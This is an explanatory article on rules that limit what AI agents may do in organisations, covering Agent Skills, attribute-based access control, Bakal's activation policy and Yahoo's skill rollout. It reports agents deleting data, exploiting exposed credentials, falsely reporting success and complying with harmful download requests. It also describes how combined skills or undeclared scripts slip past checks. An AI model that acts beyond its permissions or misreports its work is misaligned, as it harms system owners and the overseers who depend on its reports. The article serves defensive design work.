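# Rules that decide what an AI agent may do inside an organisation, by identity, environment, time and incident status

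## Agents, skills and access rules: what a reader needs first

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by choosing and taking actions through other software. Companies use agents to write and release code, answer customers, draft internal documents and look for security problems. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes agents as systems that decide and act "with limited human supervision to achieve complex goals". An organisation that gives agents access to its servers needs rules about what they may do, and those rules usually depend on circumstances. A change that is harmless on a test machine may be dangerous on the live service during an outage. Bakal (2026), in *Knowledge Activation*, uses "activation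 policy" to mean the rules that decide which packaged procedures are available to which agents under which conditions. Most of the ideas behind such a policy come from access control, the branch of computer security concerned with who may do what to which resource, and many of them are decades old.

### From a request to a tool call

Suppose a product manager asks a coding agent to add a "like" button to the company's website. The example comes from *Loop engineering*, a guide by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The agent reads the existing code, makes the edit, runs the tests and hands back the result. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides this cycle into gathering context, taking action and verifying results, and adds that the phases blend together. The model chooses each step based on what it has read so far instead of following a script, so a failed test may lead it to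 open files that the manager doesn't know about.

The model cannot access any of those files directly. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model only outputs a structured request, and other software runs the operation and passes the result back into the conversation. A tool is an operation the model can request, such as reading a file, querying a database or deploying a new version, and a tool call is a single request to use one. According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, a call contains an identifier for matching the result to the request, the name of the tool and the input. If the manager approves the button and asks for its release, the agent's next output might be a call to a tool named "deploy", with the website, the version number and the word "production" as input.

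The call is only text, and nothing happens to the website until other software acts on it. That software can check the call and refuse it. A rule written only into the agent's instructions depends on the model to follow it, but a rule enforced between the request and its execution holds whatever the model produces, provided the agent has no other route to the website.

Running the call usually requires a credential, which is a password, key or digital token that another system accepts as grounds for doing what the holder asks. Many credentials work for anyone who has them. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, makes this point about the fixed keys that programs use to call online services. Such a key does not prove identity, and it typically gives access to the whole service rather than just the part a task needs. People also leave keys unprotected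 in configuration files and logs, where an agent or an intruder may find them.

The word "production" in the deployment call names an environment, which is one of several copies of a software system. Engineers build in development, where they expect things to break. They rehearse changes in staging, which teams make as similar to the live system as is practical. Production is the live system, which serves real users and holds their orders, messages and payments. A faulty button in development may take an engineer a few minutes to fix, but in production it affects customers at once. Some damage also outlasts the repair, since restoring last week's code does not bring back orders that a mistaken command deleted this morning. Organisations therefore tend to give fewer people credentials for production, require review before a change, and confine changes to hours when someone is available to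 fix them (a change window). Separating the environments protects production only if the credentials are separate too, because anyone whose staging credentials also work in production can reach the live system.

### The Agent Skills format

An agent with access to a deployment tool still needs to know how a particular company deploys, including which checks come first, whom to notify and what to do if the new version fails. In October 2025 Anthropic introduced skills, a format for writing down such procedures. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) describes a skill as a folder containing a file named SKILL.md, which opens with a few lines of metadata followed by instructions in ordinary prose. Agent Skills' *Specification* requires a name of at most 64 characters and a description of at most 1,024 characters that covers what the skill does and when to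 use it. The folder may also hold scripts, reference documents and templates.

Agents load all this in stages, because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once. At startup the agent receives the name and description of every installed skill, which take up roughly 100 tokens (word fragments) per skill. When a description seems to fit the task, the model reads the skill's full file, and it opens the other files only if it needs them. In Anthropic's example, a skill for PDF documents keeps its form-filling instructions in a separate file and includes a script that extracts form fields, so the model doesn't have to read the script or the document. Anthropic released the format as an open standard on 18 December 2025. Two days later, Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about these tools, reported that OpenAI had added skills to the documentation of its coding agent, Codex.

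"Activating" a skill in this format means loading its text, and the model decides when to do this. The specification has no field for who may use a skill, in which environment or at what hours. Its "compatibility" field covers technical needs such as installed packages or network access. An organisation can add any entry to the "metadata" field, but an entry such as "production: forbidden" has no effect unless someone builds software that reads and acts on it. The closest field to a permission is "allowed-tools", a list of tools approved in advance. According to the specification, this field is experimental and support for it may vary between agents. A deployment skill can include the instruction "never deploy on a Friday", but the format cannot enforce it.

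Badhe, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills*, offer a formal version of the missing condition. They distinguish a skill from a tool by its procedure: a tool performs one operation, while a skill combines operations with an order of steps and ways to recover from errors. Write T(s) for the set of tools that skill s declares, and P(x) for the set of tools permitted in the agent's current situation x. Then s may activate only if

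T(s) ⊆ P(x)

that is, only if every tool the skill declares is among those permitted. A release skill that declares "run tests" and "deploy" stays off wherever deployment is out of bounds. The condition has two limits. It compares declarations, so a skill with a script that does something undeclared would pass, and Badhe and colleagues rate skills as only partly verifiable before use. It also takes P(x) as given. Working out what P(x) should contain, for this agent and at this moment, is a problem of access control.

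### Roles and attributes

Access control begins once authentication has established who is making a request. Authorisation is the decision whether to grant that request. *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (NIST Special Publication 800-162), by Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2014), is the standard American reference on rules that take circumstances into account. It begins with a simpler arrangement, in which each resource has a list of everyone who may use it. The resource's owner decides in advance who is on the list, and people accumulate permissions they no longer need unless someone removes their names.

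Role-based access control grants permissions to a job instead of a person. An analyst may read certain reports, a manager may read others, and an employee who changes jobs changes role. This works well when the job alone determines access, but each added condition multiplies the number of roles needed, a problem that Hu and colleagues call "role explosion". Suppose the rights of an agent that releases software depend on which of three environments it is working in, whether the change window is open and whether an incident (an outage or security event) is in progress. That makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 situations. Roles alone might require 12 variants of a single job, and an administrator to move the agent between them whenever conditions changed.

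Attribute-based access control makes a new decision for each request. An attribute is a named value, such as "department = cardiology", and identity and role are two attributes among many. In Hu and colleagues' definition, the decision is based on attributes of the subject (the requester) and the object (the resource), the operation requested, the "environment conditions", and a set of policies written in those terms. Their standard example is a hospital rule that lets nurse practitioners in cardiology view the records of heart patients. A nurse practitioner who joins the department gains access as soon as the hospital records the new post, without anyone editing the rule.

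The word "environment" has two meanings here. Hu and colleagues use "environment conditions" to mean the circumstances of a request: the time, the day of the week, the requester's location and the current threat level. Production is an "environment" in the software sense, but in their scheme it is a fact about the resource. The four conditions in an activation policy are classified as follows, with values from the "like" button's release.

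| Condition | Kind of attribute | Example value | Where the value might come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Subject | release agent, working for the web team | register of agents and staff |
| Environment | Object | production | label on the server |
| Time | Environment condition | Tuesday 11:00, change window open | clock and change calendar |
| Incident status | Environment condition | no incident in progress | incident tracker |

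A rule might let the web team's release agent deploy the website to production while the change window is open and no incident is in progress. A call at 11:00 on Tuesday succeeds, but an identical call at 19:00 fails because the window has closed. The main attraction of the method is that permission can change with the circumstances while the agent, the skill and the code stay the same. However, a sound rule gives the wrong answer when its inputs are wrong. A production server without a label may be treated as a test machine, and an outage that nobody has entered in the tracker won't block a deployment.

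Rules can also conflict. A company may forbid all changes over a holiday (a freeze) but permit emergency repairs during an outage, and both rules apply if an outage happens over the holiday. Hu and colleagues handle such conflicts with "metapolicy", a policy that sets the priority of other policies.

### Least privilege and refusal by default

The principle of least privilege goes back at least to *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975). It holds that every program and user should have only the permissions the job requires, which limits the damage from an accident. The agent that adds the "like" button needs to read and edit the website's code and run its tests, but it doesn't need access to the customer database.

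The other principle is to refuse whatever no rule expressly permits. Saltzer and Schroeder call it fail-safe defaults and credit it to a suggestion made in 1965. They argue that if the author of the rules forgets an entry in a list of permitted actions, the action is refused and the person refused soon complains, whereas a forgotten entry in a list of forbidden actions lets the action succeed, possibly without anyone noticing. Refusal by default still allows exceptions. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* illustrates the principle with a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders can never use to enter and insiders may use only in an emergency.

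Saltzer and Schroeder also wanted every access to be checked, and were wary of systems that save time by reusing an earlier result. When rules depend on the time or on whether there is an incident, a permission computed at 10:59 may be wrong at 11:01. Saltzer and Schroeder had no clean solution for an action already under way when its permission lapses. Letting it finish may be unacceptable, but stopping it may also do damage. Anyone running a deployment faces this choice if the change window closes halfway through.

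### The component that decides and the component that enforces

Hu and colleagues divide the system into two parts. A policy decision point determines whether the rules permit a request, and a policy enforcement point in front of the resource applies that decision. When the agent asks to deploy the button, the enforcement point holds the call and forwards the request to the decision point. The decision point collects the values it needs from their various sources, applies the rules and returns a yes or a no. The enforcement point then releases or blocks the call. A company can therefore keep its rules in one central service and enforce them in many places. However, the rules have no effect on any path without an enforcement point. If the agent holds a key that lets it reach the server directly, its request doesn't go through the decision point at all.

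The guide makes a related distinction between natural-language policy, which people write for people, and digital policy, which software can execute. Hu and colleagues observed in 2014 that many enterprises had access rules, but usually not in a form that machines could enforce. Translating these rules into digital policy is hard because ordinary sentences leave many details unspecified. For example, "No deployments during an incident" does not specify how serious the incident must be, who declares it, or whether a deployment that would end it is also banned. A person applying the rule can ask a colleague, but a decision point needs these details defined in advance.

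### What agents change

Rules like these predate AI. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder described a user who wants a file open only on weekdays between nine and four, and another who wants changes to require the agreement of two people. Such rules then required custom programming on one of a few advanced systems. NIST (2014) reported that vendors had spent a decade adding attribute-based features to their products without agreeing on what those features should be. Software requesters aren't new either. Hu and colleagues allow for a "non-person entity", such as an autonomous service, acting on behalf of a person or organisation.

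The main change is that agents choose their own steps. Least privilege depends on someone knowing in advance what a job requires, and Booth and colleagues ask how to apply it when an agent's actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". Permissions that are too tight stop the agent halfway through legitimate work, which tempts its owner to loosen them. Fisher and Galluzzo warn that an agent with broad access may delete entire datasets or codebases as it tries one path after another towards its goal. They add that narrow access does not fully remove the risk, because an agent may exploit a vulnerability or find a credential that someone has left exposed. Agents also work faster than people, so they can complete a series of harmful steps before anyone notices.

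Borrowed credentials may be the most awkward change for a policy based on identity. Fisher and Galluzzo say people commonly give agents their own passwords or run agents under their own accounts. An enforcement point then identifies the agent as the employee, so it can't apply rules that treat agents more strictly than staff. The log also records the agent's actions under the name of a person who may not have known of them. Fisher and Galluzzo want each agent to have its own identifier and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates it.

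NIST has not yet turned this advice into detailed guidance. The concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's (2026) conference talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. In November 2026 the project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, offered a summary of those comments and invited more. "SI", for "Super Intelligence", is the page's term for AI. Booth and colleagues had asked the public, among other things, whether an agent's permissions can change as its context changes.

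## The proposal: Bakal's activation policy for organisational skills

Bakal, who works at Yahoo, published *Knowledge Activation* in March 2026 and revised it in June. The paper proposes a framework with a layer called the activation policy, whose rules change an agent's permissions according to its context. The framework's main purpose, however, is to give agents knowledge specific to a company. Language models learn from public code and documentation, which don't cover how a particular company names its services, who approves a release or which hours are off limits. An agent without this knowledge guesses, an engineer corrects it, and the failed attempts use up the limited amount of text that the model can process. Bakal wants companies to write each procedure down once, as a skill short enough to load when a task needs it, and to include the permission rules in the same document. The paper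 therefore spends most of its detail on skills and little more than a paragraph on the activation policy.

### The seven parts of a skill

Bakal calls a skill that meets the full scheme an "Atomic Knowledge Unit". Each unit covers exactly one action, so deploying a service and migrating its database are separate skills. The main worked example is a skill for releasing a microservice, a small program that does one job within a larger system. The table shows each of the seven parts with its contents in that example, which Bakal abbreviates.

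| Part | Purpose | In the "Deploy Microservice" skill |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | What the skill does and when it applies | Deploy a service from the company's catalogue when a request arrives |
| Procedure | Steps to follow and mistakes to avoid | Seven steps, from checking the catalogue to notifying the owners; never skip the trial release |
| Tool bindings | Operations the agent should call | Seven, including one that starts the trial and one that completes the release |
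| Organisational metadata | Owner, environment, dependent services | Production; the catalogue supplies the owner |
| Governance constraints | Who may run it, when, and with whose consent | Deployer role; human approval for Tier-1 services; weekdays 09:00–16:00 UTC; one service only |
| Continuations | Where to go next | Verification after success, rollback after failure, the team lead if permission is denied |
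| Validators | Scripts that check the rules | Two before the release, two after it and one throughout |

A Tier-1 service is one whose failure the company ranks as most damaging. In the trial release, the agent sends 5% of traffic to the new version and watches the error rate and response time for ten minutes. If either exceeds its threshold, the agent starts a separate rollback skill. Otherwise it moves all traffic to the new version.

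The Agent Skills format already has a place for a skill's intent and procedure. Bakal adds governance constraints, continuations and validators, and replaces the format's free-form metadata with a fixed vocabulary that includes the owner, service tier and environment. An agent that can read the constraints can plan for them, for example by requesting approval for a release at the start instead of being refused halfway through. Bakal prefers giving the agent these constraints to relying on an external policy engine alone, though some other designs take the opposite approach.

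Bakal expects the runtime, the software that runs the agent and carries out its tool calls, to enforce some limits. Each skill declares which resources it may read, write, create or delete, and the runtime is supposed to reject any call outside that declaration. For example, a skill that replaces database passwords may write to the store of secrets and read the register of services, but cannot access application data. An agent with broad permissions would therefore be limited to the skill's declared access while running it. However, the paper includes no design for such a runtime, and the Agent Skills format does not require one.

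### How often existing instructions contain such rules

As evidence that agents lack these constraints today, Bakal cites a study of 2,303 instruction files for coding agents and reports that security and governance constraints appear in only 14.5% of cases. *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) drew those files from 1,925 public code repositories. The 14.5% figure measures something narrower than Bakal's wording suggests.

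They labelled a random sample of 332 files by hand, so 14.5% represents about 48 files. That figure is for their "Security" category, which covers vulnerabilities and good security practice for the software under development. An instruction to check user input for malicious code would count, but a ban on Friday deployments would fit better under their deployment and operations category. They had no category for governance. In a revised version of the study, security is at 14.8% and performance is at 14.5%. The difference between the two security figures is trivial because the sample's margin of error is nearly four percentage points either way.

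More general rules are common. *ActPlane* (2026) analyses 2,116 statements from instruction files in 64 popular repositories and finds that 64% of the statements require, forbid or set conditions on something the agent does. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) cites a count of 12,110 rules files for the code editor Cursor, in which only about 4.4% of the labelled instructions concerned security. None of these counts shows how many of the rules are enforced by software, which matters more for Bakal's argument than how many files mention security. Bakal also extends the 14.5% figure to skills, which Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues did not examine.

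### Registry, topology and activation policy

Bakal arranges the skills in three layers. The lowest is the registry, a searchable catalogue that lists each skill's inputs, outputs, tools and permissions. The next layer, the topology, records how skills connect, such as that a deployment depends on a build and a rollback follows a failed deployment. An agent asked to release a new version of the payments service can find the relevant skills in the registry, follow their connections in the topology and assemble a workflow that nobody wrote in advance.

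The activation policy is the top layer and limits which skills the agent can use along that route. The limits depend on the agent's identity, the target environment, the time of day, any active incident and "other contextual signals". In Bakal's example, a junior agent in development may have a broad set of exploratory skills, while an agent in production may have only a few that people have thoroughly vetted and approved. Bakal does not define a junior agent or explain what happens to a task that begins in development and ends in production.

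The policy also has no syntax, so an administrator implementing the example would have no fields to fill in and no operators for combining conditions. More seriously, Bakal does not specify whether the policy blocks any action its rules do not cover, which is the default Saltzer and Schroeder recommended.

The closest thing to a formal rule comes from Badhe and colleagues, whose August 2026 survey contains the tool-subset condition. Written in full, it reads

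A(x, g) = 1 ⟹ T(s) ⊆ P(x)

Here x is the agent's current state, g is its goal, and A(x, g) equals 1 when skill s activates. T(s) is still the tools the skill declares, and P(x) is still the tools the agent is permitted to use. The implication holds in one direction only, because a skill must also suit the task before it activates.

The "Deploy Microservice" skill declares seven tools, but only two change production. One starts the trial and the other completes the release. A policy could switch the skill off at weekends by removing those two from P(x), while the agent kept the other five for checking status and sending messages. It could also require approval by leaving the release tool out of P(x) until a person consents.

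The condition compares the names of tools and ignores their inputs, which is a serious limitation. An agent with permission to use the release tool on a Tier-2 service could give it the name of a Tier-1 service, and the condition would still hold. Badhe and colleagues define x to include the conversation and the agent's memory, observations, tool outputs and goals, so incident status becomes part of x only if something puts it there. If the agent has not consulted the incident tracker, x looks the same during an incident as on a day without one. A dependable policy would have to read the tracker and the clock itself.

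### Validators and the governance gradient

Governance constraints state the rules, and validators check them. A validator is an ordinary script that returns pass or fail and keeps a log of its decisions. Bakal distinguishes three kinds by when they run:

- A pre-execution validator runs before the action. It might confirm that the change window is open or that the new version has passed its tests.
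- A post-execution validator runs afterwards. It might confirm that the service is healthy and that the team can still reverse the change.
- An invariant validator runs throughout. It might check that the action has not spread beyond a single service.

Bakal expects governance staff to spend their time writing and testing these scripts instead of approving requests one by one. The timing of each script needs as much care as its content. In "Deploy Microservice", the check that the release can be reversed runs only after the release, so if the check fails, customers are already using a version that nobody can withdraw.

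Validators also determine how much supervision a skill needs. Bakal calls the range from full autonomy to full human control the "governance gradient". A skill's position on it depends largely on validator coverage, the proportion of the skill's governance requirements that scripts can verify. With complete coverage, the agent can run the skill alone. With partial coverage, people check whatever the scripts cannot, and with none, a person supervises the whole action. Between the extremes, an agent might have to notify someone without waiting for a reply, or need approval only outside business hours. The position also depends on the environment, the service tier, the sensitivity of the data and the skill's record. A new skill starts under supervision and can gain autonomy as successful runs accumulate.

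The "Deploy Microservice" skill has four governance requirements: the deployer role, approval for Tier-1 services, the change window and the limit of one service. Only the last two have validators, so its coverage is 50%. The first step of the procedure instructs the model to verify permission, but no script enforces this. Under the gradient, a person should therefore confirm the role before every release, but the governance constraints require a person only for Tier-1 releases. This makes the framework inconsistent about non-Tier-1 releases, the most routine requests the skill can receive.

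Coverage is also a questionable measure of safety. It counts only the requirements that someone wrote down, so an author who states one rule and validates it scores 100%, while a more careful author who states ten and validates eight scores 80%. A requirement counts as covered even if its validator runs at the wrong time.

Bakal does not set a minimum number of runs that the record must contain, specify who judges whether a run succeeded, or include a rule for returning a skill to supervision after a failure. After 30 successful runs in a row, the failure rate could still be almost 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that upper limit to 1% takes about 300 successful runs in a row. Even then, successful releases on quiet weekdays would be weak evidence of how the skill would perform during an outage.

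Some of this can be specified. *Learning by Doing* (Chalef, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial service from Zep AI that writes skills from agents' past work and keeps a trust value for each one. Agents sometimes report success on tasks they have failed, so the service stores an agent's report separately from the evidence for it. Only confirmation from a tool, an authorised person or an external system changes the trust value. Chalef and colleagues concede that the service can authenticate where a confirmation came from but cannot prove it is true. The service uses these confirmations to rank skills in search, whereas Bakal would use them to reduce supervision, where undeserved trust could do more harm.

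### Four requests to deploy

The deployment skill is specific enough to try on actual requests. Suppose an agent with the deployer role wants to release a new version of a service in the catalogue, and the version has passed its tests.

The request on Tuesday at 11:00 UTC is for a Tier-2 service, which is important but not critical. The window is open and the skill requires no approval, so the agent can start the trial immediately. If errors and response times stay within their limits, the agent moves all traffic to the new version at about 11:10 and notifies the service's owners.

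A request for a Tier-1 service at the same hour passes the same checks but has to wait for a person's approval. None of the seven steps includes this wait. The approval could come before the trial or between the trial and the full release, and the choice matters because the trial already exposes 5% of the traffic to the new version. No validator checks for an approval, so an agent that overlooked the requirement would still pass every scripted check. Bakal allows an agent to work on other tasks while it waits for a reply, but if the approver answers at 17:00, a window check from 11:00 is out of date.

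On Saturday the agent must refuse, whatever the tier. The third step requires it to abort outside the window, and the opening validator returns a fail. It is less clear what the agent should do next, because the skill sends failures to the rollback skill and permission denials to the team lead, and a closed window could count as either. An agent that treated the closed window as a failure might roll back a service it had never touched, replacing a working version with an older one. The skill also makes no exception for urgent repairs, so the team lead would have to arrange them by other means.

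The last request concerns a Tier-2 service on Tuesday at 15:55. The change window is open, the opening validator passes and the trial begins. The window closes at 16:00. The trial ends successfully at 16:05, and the agent moves the remaining 95% of traffic to the new version. The closing validators pass because the service is healthy and the team can roll it back. The invariant validator passes throughout because it checks how far the change spreads, not what time it is. But Bakal defines a change-window restriction as permission to execute a skill only during the designated hours, so the release has broken the rule, and the largest change took place after the window had closed. The same thing happens with any successful trial that starts after 15:50.

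The tool-subset condition doesn't prevent this if software tests it only when the skill activates, as Badhe and colleagues propose. At 15:55 all seven tools are permitted. Testing every tool call would block the full release at 16:05 but leave the service running two versions at once. If the policy withdrew all deployment tools at 16:00, the agent could neither complete the release nor undo the trial.

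A better rule would allow a deployment to start only if the whole release, including the trial, can finish within the window. Trials can overrun and approvals can arrive late, so the agent should check the window again just before the full release. If the window has closed, the agent should return the 5% of traffic to the old version, so the policy has to permit rollbacks outside the window.

### What withholding a skill removes

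An activation policy could also address Saturday releases by making the deployment skill unavailable until Monday. The agent would then lack the company's release procedure, but it could still attempt a release if it had the release tool and a working credential.

Bakal says that when no skill matches its task, an agent falls back on general reasoning and whatever documents the company already provides, without any embedded governance. This is meant to reassure companies that have written only a few skills, since their agents perform no worse than before. But the same fallback is a defect when the policy withholds a skill on purpose. The withheld document contained the trial release, the approval requirement and the limit on hours, so the agent loses these restrictions along with the instructions. It also loses the runtime's limit on resources, which is set by the active skill's declaration.

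Agents can do a good deal without skills. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 87 tasks with and without expert-written skills, keeping each task and its software environment the same. Across 18 combinations of model and agent software, the average pass rate was 50.5% with skills and 33.9% without them, so the agents kept about two-thirds of their success rate. In software engineering, the field closest to deployment, the pass rate fell from 49.2% to 37.6%, so they kept about three-quarters. These were legitimate tasks, so the experiment measured competence and not willingness to get around a ban, but it suggests that an agent can often still do the work when a skill is withheld, only less reliably.

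Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, tested harmful requests by asking models to download a program from the internet and run it, a common way to install malicious software. In one experiment they varied only the installed skills, and compliance was highest with no skills installed, at 17 of 18 trials. Compliance also depended heavily on the model. When asked directly, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 began the download in all 39 trials and ran the program in 36. Opus 4.7 stopped after the download, and Sonnet 4.6 refused. In those trials the model's refusal protected the computer, and the absence of a skill did nothing to help.

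An agent can also fail in the opposite way, by never opening a skill that the policy permits. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) reports that agents often fail to load suitable skills that are directly available, and that the problem grows when they must search a collection of 34,000 skills. Kimi, which loaded skills much more readily than other models, still did so only 86% of the time when the right ones were directly available. Li and colleagues, however, concluded that agents usually discover the skills they need. An occasional miss may not matter much for completing tasks, but it matters for governance, because an agent that finishes a release without opening the skill has read none of its constraints.

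Preventing an agent from acting therefore requires a check on the tool call or the credential. P(x) would work as that check if the runtime applied it to every call, whether or not a skill was active. Also withholding the skill would still be useful, because it would keep the agent from planning a release it could not carry out.

### Combining the validators of several skills

When an agent assembles a workflow from several skills, the workflow inherits every validator of every skill in it. Bakal draws the strong conclusion that the workflow's governance is therefore "safe by construction", and compares this to type safety in programming. A compiler that checks types rejects a program that passes text to a function that takes a number, so programs built from functions that pass this check cannot contain that kind of error.

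Running every validator catches whatever each would catch alone, but a workflow can break a rule that none of its parts breaks. For example, "Deploy Microservice" has a limit of one service. An agent that deploys two services one after the other stays within the limit each time, but the workflow as a whole changes two services. If they depend on each other, this may cause the cascading failure that the limit was meant to prevent.

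The analogy with types is limited because a compiler compares what one function produces with what the next one accepts, whereas Bakal's validators examine each skill separately. Badhe and colleagues come closer with the condition E₁ ⊆ C₂ for skills that run in sequence, which requires the intended effects of the first skill to satisfy the preconditions of the second. This could stop a deployment that relies on a database change the previous skill does not make, but it wouldn't stop a harmful workflow whose steps are compatible. Type safety has the same limit, since a well-typed program can delete a database.

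*Runaway Reaction* (2026) states the general point as a theorem. It represents a skill by its capabilities and all the orders in which an agent might use them. If a combination of two skills is safe, each skill is safe alone, because the combination includes everything that each can do. But two skills that are each safe alone can be unsafe together. If two skills have two capabilities each and share none, each skill allows four sequences, counting sequences of every length without repeats. Together they allow 64, and 56 of those are impossible with either skill alone, so inspecting the skills separately misses them.

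Wang and colleagues estimated how often such sequences are dangerous in practice. They examined 1,520 skills from the public registry ClawHub, using software that looked for eight capabilities and ten forbidden combinations, such as reading files and sending data to the internet. They found 651 skills that contained no forbidden combination on their own. These skills form 211,575 pairs, and the software flagged 22.25% of them. After people reviewed a sample of 200, Wang and colleagues estimated that only 18.2% of the flagged combinations were real risks. With an additional assumption, that comes to about 4% of all pairs, or roughly 8,600.

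*Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026) goes further and measures what happens when agents run such combinations in a closed test environment. Skills that posed almost no risk alone led to successful attacks more than 33% of the time when combined. In another test, confusion over who had authorised an action raised the rate of risky approvals from 15.7% to 27.0%. Neither study gave the skills validators of Bakal's kind, so the results do not measure how much those would help. But they do count against assuming that a workflow is safe because each of its skills is safe. A company could write a validator for entire workflows, such as one that blocks any workflow from both reading customer records and sending data outside the company. Someone would have to think of that rule, because combining the individual skills' validators would not produce it.

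Combined rules can also block legitimate work. Suppose a company allows database migrations only on Sundays between 02:00 and 04:00 UTC, and deployments only in the weekday window. If both rules apply to a whole workflow that includes a migration and a deployment, the workflow can never run. If each applies only to its own step, the code designed to use the migrated database cannot be deployed until at least 29 hours after the migration. Bakal suggests checking the constraints of several skills for consistency before execution begins, but gives no rule for deciding which prevails when they conflict, such as the "metapolicy" that Hu and colleagues use to rank one policy above another. Bakal acknowledges part of this gap, noting that the design assumes a single registry and a single activation policy and cannot settle conflicts between skill collections from different teams, which Yahoo already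 had.

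## The deployment: Yahoo's 87 skills

Bakal's revised paper includes a case study of the framework in use at Yahoo, which employs about 2,000 engineers. Bakal led the project, which began in March 2026 and had produced 87 skills by May. Of these, 79 serve the whole company and eight serve particular teams. The layer Yahoo called its activation policy was much simpler than the proposed one. It loaded skills by matching keywords and error messages, and Bakal reports no rules that vary by agent identity, environment, hour or incident status.

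### How Yahoo wrote and reviewed the skills

The team rewrote existing guides, security requirements and operating instructions in a form that agents could follow, and each skill cites the document it came from. The subjects range from setting up a new engineer's computer to deploying services and handling incidents. Engineers install the whole collection as a plugin for their AI coding assistant. If an engineer asks to deploy a new service "the Yahoo way", the assistant can follow links from one skill to the next to log in to the cloud provider, create a project, give the service its own identity, deploy it and apply the security settings.

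Every change to a skill had to pass a review with 24 criteria before the team merged it into the shared collection. The criteria include correct steps, complete citations and links to the skills that should come next. One skill drafts new skills and another scores each proposed change against the criteria, which automates some of this work.

Yahoo also required any skill that creates a cloud resource, such as a database or server, to lead to a "hardening" skill that applies the company's security settings. This covers cases where an engineer asks for a database but doesn't think to ask for a secure one.

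Yahoo enforced this rule at review, before anyone used the skill. A reviewer can confirm that the first skill names the second, but not that an agent will carry out both. *SKILL-USE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how closely agents follow skills, using eight models, two agent programs and 177 tasks. Even when an agent had opened the right skill, the best average score was 64% for completing required steps and 72% for respecting prohibitions. The tasks were harder than ordinary work, because Han and colleagues left out requirements that a strong model would meet anyway and chose tasks with tempting shortcuts. Newer models may also do better. Still, security and compliance skills had the lowest scores for respecting prohibitions, which is a concern for a safeguard that depends on the agent following instructions. To be sure that every new database is secure, Yahoo would have to inspect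 the databases or block insecure settings when an agent tries to create one.

### Activation by keyword

The coding assistant did the matching, loading a skill when an engineer's message contained certain words or a known error. For example, if an engineer pasted in a warning from a security scan of a cloud account, the assistant would load the skill that listed that warning's exact identifier. The engineer didn't need to know that the skill existed.

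This is a useful way to find instructions, but it does not control what the assistant may do. Under the rules Bakal describes, a new employee and a senior engineer who type the same request get the same skill. A request to deploy loads the deployment skill at any hour, even during an outage. Yahoo's policy had no set of permitted tools, which Badhe and colleagues write as P(x). Any limits on what the assistant could do to production would have had to come from Yahoo's existing access controls.

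Other parts of the framework also became narrower in use:

| Part | In the proposal | At Yahoo |
|---|---|---|
| Organisational metadata | Owner, environment, dependent services | Keywords and error messages that load the skill |
| Governance constraints | Who may run the skill, when, and with whose consent | Citations to company sources, and the policies the procedure applies |
| Validators | Scripts that run before, during or after the action | Checks that the agent runs after acting, in some skills |
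| Activation policy | Rules on identity, environment, time and incident status | Keyword and error-message matches |

The change to validators matters most for enforcement. Checks that run after an action cannot block it, and an agent responsible for running them may skip them. Many skills had no validators, particularly those with interactive steps or results that a script cannot easily verify. Bakal does not say how many, but names wider validator coverage as the main improvement in progress.

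The deployment therefore provides evidence about giving agents company knowledge. It leaves the proposal's conditional rules untested.

### What the survey measured

Between 1 and 15 May 2026, 67 Yahoo engineers answered an anonymous survey. Forty were active users of the plugin, eight had installed it and stopped using it, and 19 had never installed it. The plugin had 238 active installations at the time, equivalent to about 12% of the company's engineers, so the 40 active users account for roughly one installation in six.

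Active users reported saving an average of 2.6 hours a week, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 3.6 hours. Forty per cent reported saving less than an hour, while three people (8%) reported ten hours or more. Those three contributed at least 30 of the roughly 104 total hours, and without them the average would be about two hours at most. When Bakal asked what would happen if the plugin disappeared, 64% said they would miss it, and the rest said they would adjust easily or not notice.

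The result most relevant to governance is that 66% agreed the plugin helps them follow Yahoo's policies on security, compliance and cost on the first try. This reflects their opinion, as Bakal did not count policy violations with and without the skills. An engineer could agree in good faith without knowing that their assistant had left out a required security step.

Bakal tested the average answer to each of four such statements against the neutral midpoint of a five-point scale, and all four results were highly significant. The active users who responded were therefore favourable on average, but the tests do not show what the skills changed, because the midpoint is not a measurement of work without them. Half of the active users received a more capable AI model during the survey period, and about a third had recently started work on unfamiliar code. Bakal argues that the effects are too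 large for either change alone to explain, but the survey had no control group or other comparison that could confirm this.

Self-reported time savings are particularly open to doubt. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a controlled trial in 2025 in which AI tools slowed experienced developers by about 20%. In its survey of AI users a year later, participants' median estimate was that they worked three times as fast with AI as they would without it (METR, 2026). METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of added value of any group, possibly because they knew of earlier gaps between perceived and measured gains.

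Better studies are hard to run, however. METR (2026) tried to repeat its trial and judged the new data unreliable, mainly because more developers refused to take part if it meant working without AI. METR thought AI was probably speeding developers up more by then than before. Yahoo would have less trouble with this, because a control group would give up only the plugin and keep the assistant.

Bakal also checked whether only the people closest to the project benefited. Of the 40 active users, 21 worked in the business unit that maintains the skills, and their answers did not differ significantly from those of the other 19. Bakal acknowledges that groups this small cannot establish that both benefited equally. Bakal also found no link between how long people had used the plugin and how much they valued it, and takes this as evidence against a novelty effect. But the collection was only about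 two months old, so hardly anyone could have used it long enough for the novelty to wear off.

Yahoo has logs that could settle some of these questions, but Bakal did not analyse them for the paper. They record which skills load in each session, for engineers who opt in. They could show, for instance, how often an assistant loads a hardening skill after one that creates a cloud resource.

### Outdated copies

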